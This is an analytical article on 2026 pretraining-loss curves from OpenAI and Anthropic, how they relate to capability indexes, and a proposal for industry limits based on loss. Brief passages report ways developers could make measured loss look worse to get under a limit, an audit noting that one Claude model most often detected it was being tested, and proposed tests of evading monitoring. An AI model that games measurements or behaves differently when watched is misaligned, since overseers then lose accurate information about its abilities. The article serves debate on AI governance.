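Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the shape. Every model was scored on the same text, so a hard passage raises all the losses together. If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 1 across tokens, a sample of 100,000 tokens would give the average difference a standard error of about 0.003, against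 a fall of more than 0.1 in 2026. Tokens from one file aren't independent, so the real error would be larger, but it would have to be far larger to account for the fall. A small sample is more worrying if it comes from a few projects that happen to suit the newer models.

A better reason for doubt is that OpenAI measured the loss only on code, where it would fall faster than on other text if newer models trained on a larger share of code. Raschka lists the amount of code in the training mix among the things developers still have to work out. In Roberts and colleagues' small models, that share strongly affected the loss on code. A second curve, measured on novels or court judgments, would show how much of the break is specific to code.

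Tokenizer changes could also have distorted the curve, though mostly in the earlier years. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o moved to one of about 200,000. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph doesn't correct for this. If the larger vocabulary cut the number of tokens in OpenAI's sample by 5%, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per new token would equal 0.859 per old token. That would be 0.05 better than GPT-4, and the chart would have hidden nearly all of the gain. Correcting for this would make the plateau less flat and the break less sharp. It wouldn't remove the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again that year.

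The backlog is the simplest of these explanations, though the others could each have contributed. OpenAI could narrow them down by publishing the compute and date of each pretraining run.

### Why capability scores show no matching break

If lower loss means more skill, a faster fall in loss should appear as faster gains in skill. METR looked for such an acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and in its own index. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had presented METR's index a few days before OpenAI's data came out. According to Techkoll, neither index shows a break at the corresponding time.

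On 5 December, Kinniment and two colleagues at METR offered a possible reason in a research note. They think a model's score depends on how well its base model predicts text and how effectively the finished model uses additional output tokens, for example to reason, check its work or try again. Both indexes let models use output tokens freely, so both abilities raise a model's score. Which of the two was improving has varied across OpenAI's models over the years.

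With invented numbers, the idea looks like this.

| Period | Points a year from better prediction | Points a year from better use of tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| 2026 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The first contribution grows fivefold in 2026, yet the total rises at the same rate as before.

This explanation requires the two changes to cancel almost exactly, which is its weak point. That would be less of a coincidence if OpenAI has a limited number of researchers and processors and moved some of both from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did. METR presents this note as a hypothesis, and says its notes are unfinished and less reviewed than its reports.

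Other results fit this idea. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that its capabilities index began rising faster around the time reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's base models were hardly improving then, so the gain must have come from somewhere else. A companion analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found no speed-up in one of the four capability measures it compared. That measure was an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks on which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on such restricted conditions. The lack of a speed-up is also what we'd expect if progress in 2024 and 2025 consisted largely of making good use of more tokens and more attempts.

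The reverse should hold in 2026, so tests that make a model answer at once should show a break even though the broad indexes don't. An OpenAI study published on 10 November points this way. It reports that, as pretraining loss falls, models get better at complex reasoning without writing out their steps (summarised by 虎嗅网). Checking whether that ability sped up in early 2026 would directly test METR's hypothesis.

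There are also less interesting explanations. An index point may not represent the same amount of ability at 150 as at 175, so a real acceleration could look like a straight line on the index. OpenAI also released only a few models in 2026, which makes a bend in their scores hard to see.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan answered on 4 December with Anthropic's own losses. 机器之心 lists them along with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

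| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | — |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | — |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | — |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
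| Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

These losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but that doesn't show that Claude predicts text better, because the two companies used different text and, as Davidmanheim notes, Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word. If a model gives a word a probability of 0.4, its loss on that word is 0.92. If the same word is split into two tokens and its total probability stays at 0.4, the loss per token is 0.46.

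Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, although METR finds the change less clear than at OpenAI. METR attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's loss being fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. We can compare the two companies using percentages, which don't depend on how many tokens a word has. Anthropic's loss fell by about 7% a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by about 17% a year until November 2026, or 12% if we count only released models. METR's slopes for OpenAI correspond to about 2% a year before the change and 19% after it. The two companies were improving at broadly similar rates in 2026, but OpenAI had improved more slowly before. We would expect this pattern from gw's explanation.

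The table seems to show that loss tracks capability closely. Among the seven models from Fable 5 onwards, the model with the lower loss has the higher score in 20 of the 21 possible pairs. The exception is the unreleased model from August, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points lower.

However, the models' dates predict their scores just as well as their losses do. Whenever two of the seven models come from different months, the later one has the higher score. Anthropic was improving everything at once during those months, including its data, reinforcement learning and base models, so loss and score would match closely whether or not lower loss caused the higher scores. Comparisons in which only loss or only score changes are more informative, and the clearest is still the three Claude Sonnet models whose scores rose while their loss stayed the same.

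### One acceleration for each company

People were arguing about a different break before either company published its losses. METR estimated in November 2026 that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It thought AI-assisted research was probably an important reason, but couldn't rule out others.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a comment thread begun in 2024), suggested a simpler explanation. On the ECI, the industry's best models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. That acceleration was OpenAI's alone. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If coding agents had added a second acceleration to the first, the frontier should be moving four times as fast as it originally did, but it isn't, and each company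 has sped up only once. The writer therefore suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may have had the same cause as OpenAI's, the start of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, a year or so later.

Anthropic's loss curve, published later, only partly fits the idea that its late-2025 break repeated OpenAI's. OpenAI's loss stayed flat from GPT-4o to o3, as expected if the gain came from reinforcement learning alone. Anthropic's loss, however, fell from 0.279 to 0.250 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5, while the capability score rose by 29 points, so better base models must have contributed to that rise. Anthropic may well have adopted reinforcement learning late, but that can't explain the whole break.

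A third reading gives more weight to model size. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores in several ways, for instance with only the released models or only the Opus family. dprkay guesses that scores jumped substantially when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model, and then accelerated moderately as the company's staff began to use it. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits the points quite well.

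With so few models, it is hard to distinguish a single faster trend from a jump followed by a smaller change of pace. The difference matters because a jump from a larger model happens only once, while a faster trend continues.

### Would a limit on loss limit capability?

Pachocki published the curve to support a proposal that AI companies agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not go beyond each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This would work only if a limit on loss also limits what models can do.

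Pachocki gives several reasons to think loss would work as a limit. It sums up a wide range of abilities in a single number, and it doesn't saturate as a benchmark does once models get nearly everything right. Developers might use it to anticipate skills that nobody has thought to test, and they can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

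Loss doesn't measure the capabilities that reinforcement learning adds. For example, a loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

The second is that developers could easily make the loss look worse, even without outright cheating. 机器之心 lists some of Kaplan's examples, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding a second objective to the loss, or leaving the test text in a slightly different format from the training text. Each of these can raise the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. For example, a developer could stop pretraining while the learning rate, and therefore the loss, is still high, measure the loss then, and lower the rate in a later stage.

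Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing by raising it. To lower its ECI score, a developer would have to make a worse product or lie about its results. Zach Stein-Perlman made much the same objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures would be easier to game than pretraining loss, but conceded that a developer could trivially sabotage the loss on a particular dataset.

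Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning. They could even move next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. Kaplan thinks this route may be more dangerous, because reinforcement learning amplifies any flaw in how a training task awards points. In an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together, the larger ones misbehaved less, with scores from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan calls this result preliminary, since Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested.

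All three drawbacks concern the gap between a base model and a finished one. Even for base models, a common limit would require the companies to measure loss in the same unit. Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale, far below the 0.68 that Pachocki associates with skills nobody has seen yet. In reply to Davidmanheim's objection, several OpenAI researchers said that adjusting for the tokenizer isn't hard. One can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. The companies would also have to agree on a text to measure loss on, and keep it out of everyone's training data.

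Kaplan would keep the loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model, including the ECI, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Compute is missing from both charts

Neither company said how much compute each model took. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that many used far fewer. Meta's largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024. Some of the most capable models of 2026 therefore used less than 2.7 times as much compute as an open model from two years earlier.

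Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, so a model's pretraining loss now predicts its abilities much better than its training compute does. A developer that kept up its pace of research might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run. Compute in general is still perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. Kaplan and McCandlish led the 2020 study that found the power law in compute. That law is compatible with Kaplan's argument because it describes what happens when a developer changes the compute but not the method, and methods have changed since then.

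We also can't infer the compute from the losses, because that requires knowing the floor of the loss. 杨 reports that Pachocki acknowledges nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's text. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor shrinks with compute as in the corrected Chinchilla formula. If the floor is 0.3, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removes a quarter of that part, and a developer with unchanged methods would need about five times the compute. If the floor is 0.6, the same fall removes almost half of it, and the developer would need about 40 times the compute.
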